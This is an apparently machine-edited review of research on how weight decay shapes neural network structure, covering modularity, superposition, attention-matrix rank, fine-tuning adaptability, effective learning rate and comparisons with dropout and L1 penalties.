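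The score rose modestly as Lange and colleagues increased the L2 penalty, perhaps because ReLU prevents the weights from rotating freely. They had predicted that the penalty would hardly affect the score, because rotating the weights leaves the penalty unchanged.

Dropout raised the score most, mainly by making neurons within a group behave almost identically. The number of groups hardly changed. A higher score can therefore reflect duplication rather than a better division into separate jobs. Lange and colleagues say that the effect of dropout has little to do with the ordinary meaning of a module.

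The groups also depended on the similarity measure. Some measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and others compared how they affect outputs. The two kinds often put the same neurons into different groups, so someone looking for modules in a network could find two incompatible sets of modules.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked at the weights instead. They divided image classifiers into twelve groups of neurons and measured the share of each group's connection weight that leads to other groups. In untrained MLPs, this share averages about 86%. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, notes that multiplying all weights by the same factor does not change the share. Weight decay can therefore affect it only by changing the weights relative to one another.

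A network with a few strong connections and many weak ones may be easy to divide even if those connections are arranged at random. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In MLPs, an L2 penalty made the trained network easier to divide but reduced its advantage over the shuffled copies. Much of the apparent modularity thus came from the distribution of weight sizes rather than from which neurons the weights connected.

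The same penalty made small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, easier to divide, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues saw both effects only before they pruned the networks by removing the smallest weights. After pruning, convolutional networks trained with L2 were not reliably easier to divide than untrained ones.

Some L2-trained MLPs also got extreme scores because they contained small groups of neurons with almost no connection to the rest. Filan and colleagues discarded and retrained these networks because the scores were largely uninformative about the main part of the network. They call the penalty's effects "irregular".

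The structure of the task also mattered. Filan and colleagues placed two digit images side by side and found that the network's advantage over its shuffled copies was larger when it had to add independent digits modulo 10 than when both images showed the same digit. Adding independent digits favors processing the halves separately. Neither they nor Lange and colleagues studied transformers, so these results may not carry over to attention heads.

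### When the training loss is enough

Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network had about 60 weights for each training example, so it could easily memorise the examples. The sorting network has only about 49,000 weights, while its training lists contain 1.5 million numbers to predict, so it cannot realistically store every answer separately. Urdshals and Urdshals found no difference between its loss on training lists and on new ones.

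In modular addition, weight decay pushed the network to replace its stored answers, but the attention heads in list sorting split the range while the loss was still falling. Better sorting lowered the training loss directly, so training on the data could cause the split without weight decay.

The same reasoning applies to the sequences that Yüksel and colleagues used. The heads specialised in the same order when every training step used new sequences, so memorising could not help. With too few sequences, the network went through fewer stages. With only 600, it still put little attention on the third group after it had begun to fit noise in the training data.

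Weight decay affected the sorting network's structure even though there was no gap between training and test loss. Removing it left the network with noisier tables and a higher circuit rank. Training the network on progressively fewer lists, with and without decay, would directly test whether memorising makes decay necessary. If it does, the two versions should begin to differ in how well they sort new lists once the training set is small enough to memorise.

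## Superposition: how weight decay changes the number of features sharing a space

In the sorting network, each head had 48 channels for 51 numbers, almost enough to represent each number separately. Language models have far less room, since they represent fifty thousand tokens or more, and an unknown number of more abstract features, in at most a few thousand dimensions. This is possible only with superposition, where features have overlapping directions. Weight decay can reduce the number of features that share a space, but it can also push related features closer together.

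### Three features in two dimensions

In the earlier example of three features in a plane, directions of length one can be written as

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and stores the sum as one point. To read a feature back, it multiplies each coordinate of that point by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the products.

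| Active features (strength 1) | Stored point | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show the benefit and the limit of superposition. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative interference and recovers that feature exactly. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and no method can tell this apart from no features being active.

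Shi and colleagues also calculate the benefit of storing two features in opposite directions along a line, when each is present with probability p. The expected squared error is 2p² if the network stores both features and p if it stores only one. For p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05.

The overlap makes the network hard to interpret. In the plane, the first coordinate rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, so different combinations of features can produce the same value. Neurons can also respond to several features when the feature directions are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, but then rotating the axes separates the features. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other, so no rotation separates them.

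Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict it. For the two features on a line, the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, but a ReLU readout explains nearly all of it when the features are rare. A weak result from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

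### Connections that exist only because of overlap

The readings for single features form a table, with a row for the active feature and a column for each reading:

[1 −½ −½; −½ 1 −½; −½ −½ 1].

The negative entries in this table serve no purpose, though they could be read as each feature suppressing the other two. The ideal table would have zeros in their place, but a network with two dimensions can't produce that table because its rank is three.

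Turner, Wu and Batson found entries of this kind in a trained transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They define interference weights as connections between interpretable parts of a network that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

The transformer has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 dimensions for 4,096 tokens. To get interpretable parts, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output with few features active at a time. They then multiplied the matrices together to find the about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

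In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the network has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output raises the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises without it. The connection to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest ones from "IN". But large connections aren't always misleading. In a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones make the bytes that begin Chinese characters more likely, and they lower the loss.

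Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the original network. Turner and colleagues suspect that a readable description would also require a better choice of features.

They trained the transformer without weight decay, so the study can't show whether decay would reduce the number of interference weights.

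### A toy model with adjustable decay

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied weight decay in a toy model that Anthropic researchers had introduced in 2022. (Xu also uses the word "superposition", but for directions in the space of weights.) The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ and then has a random strength between 0 and 2. Otherwise its value is zero. The network compresses the list into m dimensions and tries to restore it:

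h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b).

The loss is the squared difference between y and x, summed over all features and averaged over inputs. Row i of W is the direction of feature i. The row's length tends to be close to 0 or 1, so Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if the length exceeds ½.

The paper's main sweep covered networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, trained at ten decay strengths γ between −1 and 1. When γ is positive, each step shrinks the weights as AdamW does. When γ is negative, each step pulls every row of the weight matrix towards length one, which the paper calls weight growth.

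At the low end of this range, the networks represented nearly all 1,000 features. With large positive γ, they represented only about as many features as they had dimensions, so a network with 100 dimensions represented about 10% of them. The pattern was similar whether features were equally common or some were much more common than others.

The low end of the sweep, which Liu and colleagues describe as small weight decay, is actually negative and pushes the weights to grow. The ten values are evenly spaced and skip zero, so every run has either decay or growth. The weakest positive setting, about 0.11, is also quite strong. With a peak learning rate of 0.01 and 20,000 steps, it amounts to roughly 11 time constants of decay, compared with just over one for the typical language-model setting in the first table.

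### Why rare features disappear first

The earlier result on products of weights helps explain why decay can remove whole features. The network uses row i twice, to store the feature and to read it back, so a feature that is active alone returns multiplied by s, the squared length of its row. With an L2 penalty, and leaving out the bias and the other features, its share of the penalised loss is

(4/3)p(1 − s)² + (λ/2)s,

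where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. The penalty is proportional to s, so it can make s exactly zero. The minimum is at

s = 1 − 3λ/(16p),

or at zero if p is below 3λ/16. With λ = 0.01, a feature that is active in 10% of inputs has s = 0.98, and one that is active in 1% has s = 0.81. A feature that is active in 0.1% of inputs disappears. The cut-off would be different with AdamW, which pulls less strongly on weights with small gradients.

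Weight decay can also remove features that the network has room to represent. When some features were much more common than others and the decay strength γ was close to 1, Liu and colleagues' networks sometimes represented fewer features than they had dimensions. Networks with m dimensions came closest to representing exactly the m most common features when γ was about 0.5.

### The cost of avoiding overlap

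When features hardly overlap, the loss comes almost entirely from the features the network doesn't represent, and is about 4/3 times the sum of their probabilities. Suppose that one feature is active on average and that each feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The 100 most common features then account for 69% of all activity, and a network that represents only these has a loss of 0.41. A network with 200 dimensions that represents the 200 most common features would have a loss of 0.29.

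When all features are represented, the loss comes mainly from interference. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

This is ½ for three features in a plane, so the arrangement above is the best possible. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is only 0.095. The squared overlap is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m, so doubling the number of dimensions roughly halves the loss.

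Liu and colleagues confirmed this with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (m). With weight growth, the loss was proportional to 1/m raised to a power between 0.89 and 1.01 for three patterns of feature frequency. With a decay of 0.1, the relationship between loss and m depended on the pattern. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. In this model, the easier-to-read representation is therefore less accurate. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition in language models.

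Narrow networks can also drop features for reasons unrelated to decay. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied the width and the data in the same toy model. With 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time, narrow networks left some out entirely. The width needed to represent all n features grows roughly as E·ln(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For these values, the required width is roughly 265 times a constant.

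The loss fell in proportion to 1/m only above this width. Below it, the networks still represented more features than they had dimensions. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the rarest were the last to gain a direction as the width increased. If a network does not represent a rare feature, the cause could therefore be its width, its weight decay or both.

### Overlap in language models

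Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. No row had a length close to zero, although there were far more tokens than dimensions (m). The average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for each model family and dataset, the loss was proportional to 1/m raised to the power 0.91.

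By Liu and colleagues' criterion, these language models are in strong superposition, even though their developers didn't use weight growth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss function may be one reason. In the toy model, zero is nearly always the right output for a rare feature. In a language model, however, a token whose row is all zeros would have a logit of zero in every context and might still receive some probability. The network can lower this probability by giving the token a direction that points away from the current context.

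So although weight decay removes rare features from the toy model, it may not remove rare tokens from a language model. Liu and colleagues expect decay to reduce superposition in language models, but they did not compare models trained with different amounts of decay. Even if a token's row has non-zero length, that doesn't show that the network can predict the token accurately.

### Features that occur together

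The toy model's features are independent of one another, but words in real text are correlated. For example, "Christmas" appears more often in texts that mention December. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that interference between such words can be useful.

Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength. They can share one direction, each with length 0.71. Each reading is then the average of the two strengths, which is correct for both features. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for separate directions of length one. But if only one feature occurs, both readings are half its strength.

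Weight decay also favours shared patterns when there are many features, because they reduce the sum of squared weights. If each feature has its own direction of length one, and ReLU removes the interference, the sum is about equal to the number of features. If the features vary together in only m independent ways, the network can represent those m patterns instead, and the sum is only m. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, this reduces the sum from about 10,000 to 800.

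Prieto and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the network had the same form as Liu and colleagues' toy model. With 200 dimensions, the directions of words with related meanings formed clusters, such as sports and names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay with a coefficient of 4 brought them back. The comparison relies on two-dimensional maps of the directions at only two decay strengths, 0 and 4, so it doesn't show how the effect changes between them.

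Weight decay thus acted much like reducing the network's width. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found a similar effect in image transformers with 384-dimensional embeddings. As they increased weight decay, the networks used fewer dimensions and interference between features rose. They suggest that this could make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that cause wrong answers.

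### Two kinds of circle

The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in the Wikipedia networks. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and analyzing the word counts alone gives the same circle. Interference from "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". When a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network's output doesn't falsely include the word.

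Correlations can't explain the circles in modular addition, because every pair of numbers occurs only once and no two numbers are correlated. These circles supply the sines and cosines the network needs to calculate the answer. Prieto and colleagues confirmed this in an MLP trained on addition modulo 113. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the key waves in the embeddings and 3% when they removed only those waves. So a circle can be part of an algorithm, or it can merely reflect which words appear together.

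### Features kept and features arranged

The results of Liu and colleagues are compatible with those of Prieto and colleagues because the two studies used different data and measures. Under strong weight decay, a network trained on independent features reduces its weights by dropping the rare ones, since the features have no common pattern to share. If the features are related, the network can represent them with shared directions instead.

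Counting features by the length of their directions would be misleading for text. If k features always occur together, a network can give each one a length of 1/√k along a shared direction and still recover them all. When k is four or more, this length is at most ½, so Liu and colleagues' criterion would count none of them as represented.

For independent features, weight decay can make a network easier to interpret by bringing it closer to having a separate direction for each feature. But the network is simpler partly because it has lost information about rare features, so someone studying it can't learn how it would have handled them.

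The directions of related features show which words tend to occur together, but not how well the network represents each word. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, poorly reconstructed words, with less than 30% of their variance explained, still formed meaningful clusters. For example, medical and astronomical terms occupied separate parts of a cluster of scientific words, even though the network only partly reconstructed many of them.

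Features also do not each have a direction that works by itself. The network explained more than half of the variance in "Beatles" when given whole texts, but it could hardly reconstruct the word when given only that word. In 81% of the test texts that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. A researcher who activated only the direction for "Beatles" might wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the word.

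## Language models: the rank of attention matrices and later adaptability

Most of the small networks described so far saw the same few thousand examples many times. A language model usually sees each piece of text about once during pretraining, the first phase in which it learns to predict the next token, so it gains little from memorising a passage. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights in this way. Even without weight decay, the models' loss was nearly the same on training text and new text.

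The earlier argument that weight decay lowers the rank of matrix products does not depend on repeated examples, so the query-key and value-output products are a natural place to look for any effect of weight decay on the structure of language models.

### Rank in a model with 125 million weights

Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They followed GPT-3's design and used AdamW. To isolate the effect on attention, they varied λ only for the attention matrices.

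They measured rank by adding up a matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest, until the total reached 95% of the sum. The pseudo-rank is the fraction of singular values included in that total. If a head has 64 equally strong directions, reaching 95% takes 61 of them, so the pseudo-rank is 0.95. If half the directions are only a tenth as strong as the others, it takes 47, and the pseudo-rank is 0.73. The pseudo-rank can therefore fall without any direction disappearing.

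Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both products, and even the common setting of λ = 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. Kobayashi and colleagues plot the ranks as curves and call the reduction drastic.

They also tested whether attention and MLPs need different amounts of decay. The table gives the perplexity on new text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

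| λ for the MLPs | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

The best result came from λ = 0.25 for the MLPs and 0.1 for attention. It was only 0.06 better than the result with 0.25 everywhere, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gain from separate settings is uncertain. Decay in the MLPs made more difference than decay in attention. Some decay in attention still helped, so a lower rank did not always mean worse performance.

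Kobayashi and colleagues also examined LLaMA 2, a model with 7 billion weights. In its attention heads, the L2 penalty on each pair of matrices almost equals the nuclear norm of their product, as the theory predicts for training with weight decay. This doesn't show how much decay lowered the rank, because there is no LLaMA 2 trained without decay for comparison. Matrices that start small and balanced could also stay nearly balanced without decay, since plain gradient descent preserves their initial imbalance as they grow.

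### Near full rank at the usual setting

Han and colleagues repeated the measurement in larger models of two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. They also found that the rank fell as λ rose, but at λ = 0.1 the attention matrices of OLMo-2 were still close to full rank, meaning the maximum that the head size allows. OLMo-2 1B has 128 channels per head, so its products have rank at most 128, while the residual stream has 2,048 dimensions.

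At λ = 1, the rank of OLMo-2's query-key product was about half as high, while its value-output product stayed close to full rank. In Llama-2, the rank of the value-output product hardly changed up to λ = 1 but collapsed at higher values, where the models also performed much worse. Stronger decay thus limits how a head can compare tokens well before it limits what information the head can copy.

The length of training may explain part of the disagreement about λ = 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues trained for about 103,000 steps, judging by their batch size, with a peak learning rate of 0.001. At λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink a starting weight to less than 1% of its initial value by the end of training. Han and colleagues' shorter OLMo-2 runs had about 14,300 steps and a peak learning rate of 0.0004, so about 73% would remain. A matrix that keeps most of its random starting weights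 will normally have nearly full rank.

In a run with seven times as much data, Han and colleagues did find lower ranks at λ = 0.1. The final released OLMo-2 1B had far more training than either run, yet its attention matrices are also nearly full rank. Han and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule matters. The run with lower ranks kept its learning rate constant for much of training, while the other two lowered it gradually. So neither the coefficient nor the length of training is enough to predict the rank.

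### Adaptability after fine-tuning

Han and colleagues mainly studied plasticity, a model's ability to learn from further training. They pretrained models that differed only in λ and then fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Of the twelve tasks, six required written-out reasoning, five covered language and common sense, and one covered refusing harmful requests. The table shows which of the tested λ values gave the best pretraining loss and which gave the best average score on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

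| Model | Training tokens per weight | Tested λ | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | ten values, 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | ten values, 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | eleven values, 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

(They fine-tuned only five of the eleven OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per weight.)

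In every group, the λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning was above the usual 0.1. In four of the five groups, it was also higher than the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In two groups, the best value was 1.0, the highest tested, so a higher one might have done better.

The clearest case is OLMo-2 trained on 140 tokens per weight. Its pretraining loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1, yet the two models with higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final score, not by the improvement, so a model could also score well because it was already better before fine-tuning. That explanation is unlikely here because the models with better final scores had worse pretraining losses.

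Stronger decay also lowered scores on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning, with the three models averaging 61%, 60% and 56%. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay does not seem to affect these scores, which is true of most of their models but not of the one that averaged 56%. They also found that more adaptable models sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

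Han and colleagues trained nine more OLMo-2 models, combining three values of λ with three learning rates. At each learning rate, stronger decay led to better results after fine-tuning. This was also true across 216 fine-tuned models that varied the fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

### Does the lower rank make models adaptable?

The main experiments varied only λ, so they show that stronger decay during pretraining caused the better results, but not that it did so by lowering the rank. Han and colleagues conjecture that a lower query-key rank keeps a model from fitting noise in the pretraining data, leaving it with patterns useful for other tasks, though they describe their evidence for this as correlational.

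Along with the rank, weight decay affected how easily a linear probe could read information from the model. Han and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether a film review was positive and which of four topics a news article was about. At every layer, the probes were generally more accurate for models with stronger decay. Models with higher probe accuracy also tended to do better after fine-tuning.

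The second is overfitting. In OLMo-2 trained on 20 tokens per weight, the gap between the finished model's loss on new text and its loss on training text shrank steadily as λ rose. So even a model trained on each text only once retains something specific to that text, although D'Angelo and colleagues' measurements suggest that this effect is small.

The value-output rank is an unlikely cause, because it hardly changed over the range in which adaptability improved. The query-key rank could still be the cause. One could test this by strengthening the decay on only the query and key matrices, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for attention as a whole, and then fine-tuning the models. If they adapted no better, the benefit would have to come from decay elsewhere, such as in the MLPs.

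### Weight decay as a change in the learning rate

Without weight decay, the weights of a language model usually grow during training, so each step turns them by a smaller angle. The effective learning rate measures this as the ratio

η/‖w‖.

According to *MuonGS* (2026), van Laarhoven derived this ratio in 2017 for Adam, in networks where the scale of the weights has no effect.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether the effective learning rate also explains the effect of weight decay in a transformer, where scale does matter. They trained GPT-2 on web text with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 and recorded the effective learning rate at each step. They then trained the model without decay, adjusting the ordinary learning rate to reproduce the recorded values. The loss curves matched throughout training. Weight decay had therefore lowered the loss by keeping the effective learning rate higher, and a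 different learning-rate schedule could do the same.

The match held only with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, the runs without decay broke down midway. In another bfloat16 experiment, with a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay broke down late in training, while decay kept training stable. Weight decay thus has a practical use that the effective learning rate doesn't account for.

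*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made the test more precise by matching the ratio for each weight matrix. (This Liu group is different from the one that studied superposition.) For a Llama model with 124 million weights, the loss without decay then differed from the loss at λ = 0.1 by 0.0048 on average. Changing only the random starting weights changed the loss by 0.011, more than twice as much.

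A further 26 comparisons, covering three optimisers and models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, used different prescribed schedules for the learning rate and the weight norm but kept the ratio between them the same. The average difference in loss was below 0.005 in every case. The losses matched less closely without a normalisation step on the queries and keys, and less closely still when the scale factors in the other normalisation steps were fixed during training.

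Liu, Zheng and colleagues also found that smaller weights are not beneficial in themselves. They kept the weight norm low early in training, as weight decay does, but let it grow faster towards the end. This gave a lower final loss than ordinary decay because the larger norm reduced the effective learning rate when small steps were more useful.

### Could the lower rank be a side effect?

If weight decay acts mainly through the effective learning rate, the low rank of attention matrices might also be a result of it. A short calculation shows how. Write u for Adam's rescaled gradient, so that each step is

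w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu.

Now divide the weights after t steps by (1 − ηλ)^t and call the result z. The same step becomes

z ← z − η/(1 − ηλ)^(t+1) · u.

This is training without weight decay, but with a learning rate that grows exponentially. For η = 0.0004 and λ = 1, it would grow about 55-fold in 10,000 steps. If u depends only on the direction of the weights, w and z always differ only in length. Multiplying all singular values by the same factor doesn't change the pseudo-rank, so it would be the same in both runs at every step. In such a network, one could attribute a low rank to the growing learning rate just as well as to the shrinking weights.

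The calculation is only approximate in a real transformer. Adam averages gradients from different steps, and the size of the query and key matrices affects how sharply a head attends unless the network normalises the queries and keys. The two runs could therefore end with different ranks, even with the same effective learning rate and almost the same loss. Liu, Zheng and colleagues limit their claims to the loss and note that runs with matching loss curves may still differ in their weights, internal representations or performance on later tasks.

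Pairs of runs like theirs would allow a direct test. If a run without decay reached the same attention rank as the matching run with decay, the low rank would be a side effect of the learning-rate schedule that decay creates. If its rank stayed higher, the shrinking of the weights would itself contribute to the low rank. Fine-tuning both models would show whether the same holds for adaptability. Han and colleagues' runs at three learning rates don't answer the question, because raising the ordinary learning rate by a fixed factor does not reproduce that schedule.

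Fixing the norm of the weights also controls the effective learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lists proposals that replace weight decay in this way. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) notes that the learning rate then directly sets the size of each update relative to the weights. Such a method might affect the rank much as weight decay does, because when a step increases a matrix's norm, restoring the norm shrinks all the entries by the same factor, including those that the loss no longer maintains.

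### The averaging window

Wang and Aitchison's averaging window of 1/(ηλ) steps, whose best length is a roughly constant share of the data, offers another way to compare these runs. In Han and colleagues' OLMo-2 runs, calculated with the peak learning rate, the λ with the lowest pretraining loss gives these windows:

| Tokens per weight | Steps | Best λ | Window (steps) | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
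| 20 | about 14,300 | 0.6 | about 4,200 | 29% |
| 140 | about 100,000 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 25% |

The best λ fell sixfold when the data grew sevenfold, as the averaging account predicts. The three Llama-2 models fit less well, since their best windows cover between 17% and 84% of the run. But Han and colleagues tested few values of λ near the best one, so these percentages are imprecise.

With λ = 0.1, the window in the shorter OLMo-2 run would be 25,000 steps, longer than the run itself. A study that finds no structural change at λ = 0.1 may therefore have ended training too early. The schedule also matters. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* recommends lowering λ in proportion to the learning rate, so halving the learning rate also halves λ and cuts the decay per step to a quarter. It reports that Thinking Machines Lab used this kind of decay for its large model Inkling.

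The averaging account explains how long an update affects the weights, but not which algorithm the network learns. It is compatible with weight decay favoring low-rank matrices, because a direction that stops receiving updates fades from the average.

### Direct tests of interpretability

Rank and adaptability are at best indirect evidence about whether a person can understand a model. Circuit size and sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activations into many features with only a few active at a time, offer more direct measures. However, no published study seems to have used either to compare language models that differ only in weight decay. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study how removing weights from a finished model changes its features, but it doesn't vary the decay during training. Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times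 smaller in sparse transformers than in ordinary ones with a similar loss, but they made the transformers sparse by forcing most weights to be zero.

Han and colleagues' probes come closer to showing that weight decay reduces superposition in language models, since stronger decay makes some information easier to read. But they don't establish this, because sentiment and topic are broad properties, and a probe can find them even if the model represents thousands of finer features in overlapping directions.

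*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) directly tests the effect of weight decay on attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of a head's attention although its content matters little. The head copies very little from this token, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. The paper counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. The models tested have ten layers of eight heads and about 60 million weights, not counting the embedding and unembedding. They were trained for 20,000 steps on a dataset of 5 billion tokens, or about four passes over the data.

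| λ | Heads with an attention sink | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 38% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0% | 5.24 |

Attention sinks appeared without weight decay, and values of λ up to 0.01 barely changed how common they were. At λ = 0.5 they were more than twice as common, but at still higher values they disappeared as the model stopped learning properly. The effect of stronger decay also reverses in the composition tasks.

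The effective learning rate could also explain this result. Models with smaller learning rates had fewer attention sinks, even when they trained for more steps to compensate. The experiment varied λ without matching the effective learning rate, so it can't separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear whether more attention sinks make a model easier to understand. A head that is idle on most inputs leaves less to explain on those inputs. But anyone who uses its attention pattern to see where it gets its information would be misled, because the token with the most attention contributes almost nothing.

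## Weight decay compared with dropout, L1 penalties and enforced zeros

Weight decay is one of several ways to restrict a network during training, and the others do not produce the same structure. Nanda and colleagues tested two of them on modular addition by replacing weight decay in their transformer with either dropout or an L1 penalty. They kept all other settings the same and ran three random seeds per configuration.

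### Accurate networks with less readable embeddings

Dropout set each MLP neuron to zero with probability p during training and scaled up the others to compensate. All three seeds generalised at p = 0.2 and at p = 0.5. The table compares these networks, which learned addition modulo 113, with five that learned addition modulo 109 under weight decay.

| Training | Held-out accuracy | Gini coefficient, embedding | Key frequencies | Logit variance explained by the wave formula |
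|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | above 99.95% | 0.68–0.78 | 4–5 | 95–99% |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | above 99.95% | 0.20–0.26 | 5–7 | 86–89% |
| Dropout, p = 0.2 | about 99.6% | 0.19–0.20 | 8–9 | 71–74% |

The embedding's Gini coefficient lay between 0.55 and 0.80 across all the weight-decay set-ups, which also varied the modulus, number of layers and amount of data. No dropout network came close to this range. Yet two of the three networks with p = 0.5 had a test loss below 10⁻⁸, lower than that of any weight-decay network. A network can therefore solve the task extremely well without an embedding that is sparse in frequencies.

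Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons. Dropout networks seem to take longer to grok, so training may have ended too early. These networks also need redundancy, because dropout may remove any neuron at a given step. The second reason agrees with Lange and colleagues' finding that dropout makes neurons duplicate each other.

The random starting weights offer another possible explanation. They contain every frequency at about equal strength, and without weight decay nothing steadily removes them. If six of the 56 frequencies are four times as strong as the rest, they hold 32% of the total strength but make up 11% of the frequencies. The Gini coefficient is the difference, about 0.22. If the other 50 frequencies shrink to a tenth of their strength, the coefficient rises to 0.72. The first value falls within the range for dropout and the second within the range for weight decay, although the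 six key frequencies are the same in both cases.

So the low coefficients may partly reflect leftover weights alongside a similar circuit. Someone reading the embedding would still have to separate the circuit from those weights. Training the finished dropout networks further with weight decay would show how much of the difference disappears.

### Why L1 penalties failed on modular addition

Nanda and colleagues tried L1 penalties with λ = 1, 10 and 100, and none of the networks generalised. They suggest that an L1 penalty favours few nonzero weights in the network's ordinary axes, whereas the Fourier algorithm uses few frequencies.

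One column of the embedding table, with an entry for each of the 113 numbers, illustrates the conflict. The table below compares a column that contains a single wave with one that is zero everywhere except at the number 5. In both, the squared entries sum to 1. The comparison's last column shows the L1 penalty when it is applied to the strengths of the waves that make up each pattern instead of to the entries.

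| Pattern | L2 penalty | L1 penalty on entries | L1 penalty on wave strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave | 1 | 9.6 | 1 |
| One number | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |

The ordinary L1 penalty is almost ten times as large for a wave as for a single entry. An L2 penalty is the same for both patterns, so it neither favours nor discourages waves.

However, the experiment is weak evidence for this explanation because the penalties may have been too strong. A network with all its weights at zero can only guess, which gives a loss of 4.73. If the penalty was λ times the sum of all absolute weights, at λ = 1 any network whose absolute weights add up to more than 4.73 has a higher penalised loss than the all-zero network. Even if the embeddings made up this entire total, the absolute values of each number's 128 entries could add up to only 0.04 on average. If the penalty used the average absolute weight instead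 of the sum, it would be far weaker and this objection would not apply.

Nanda and colleagues also applied Adam's rescaling to the L1 penalty, whereas AdamW decouples weight decay from that rescaling. A fairer comparison would use decoupled L1 shrinkage and test a range of much smaller coefficients.

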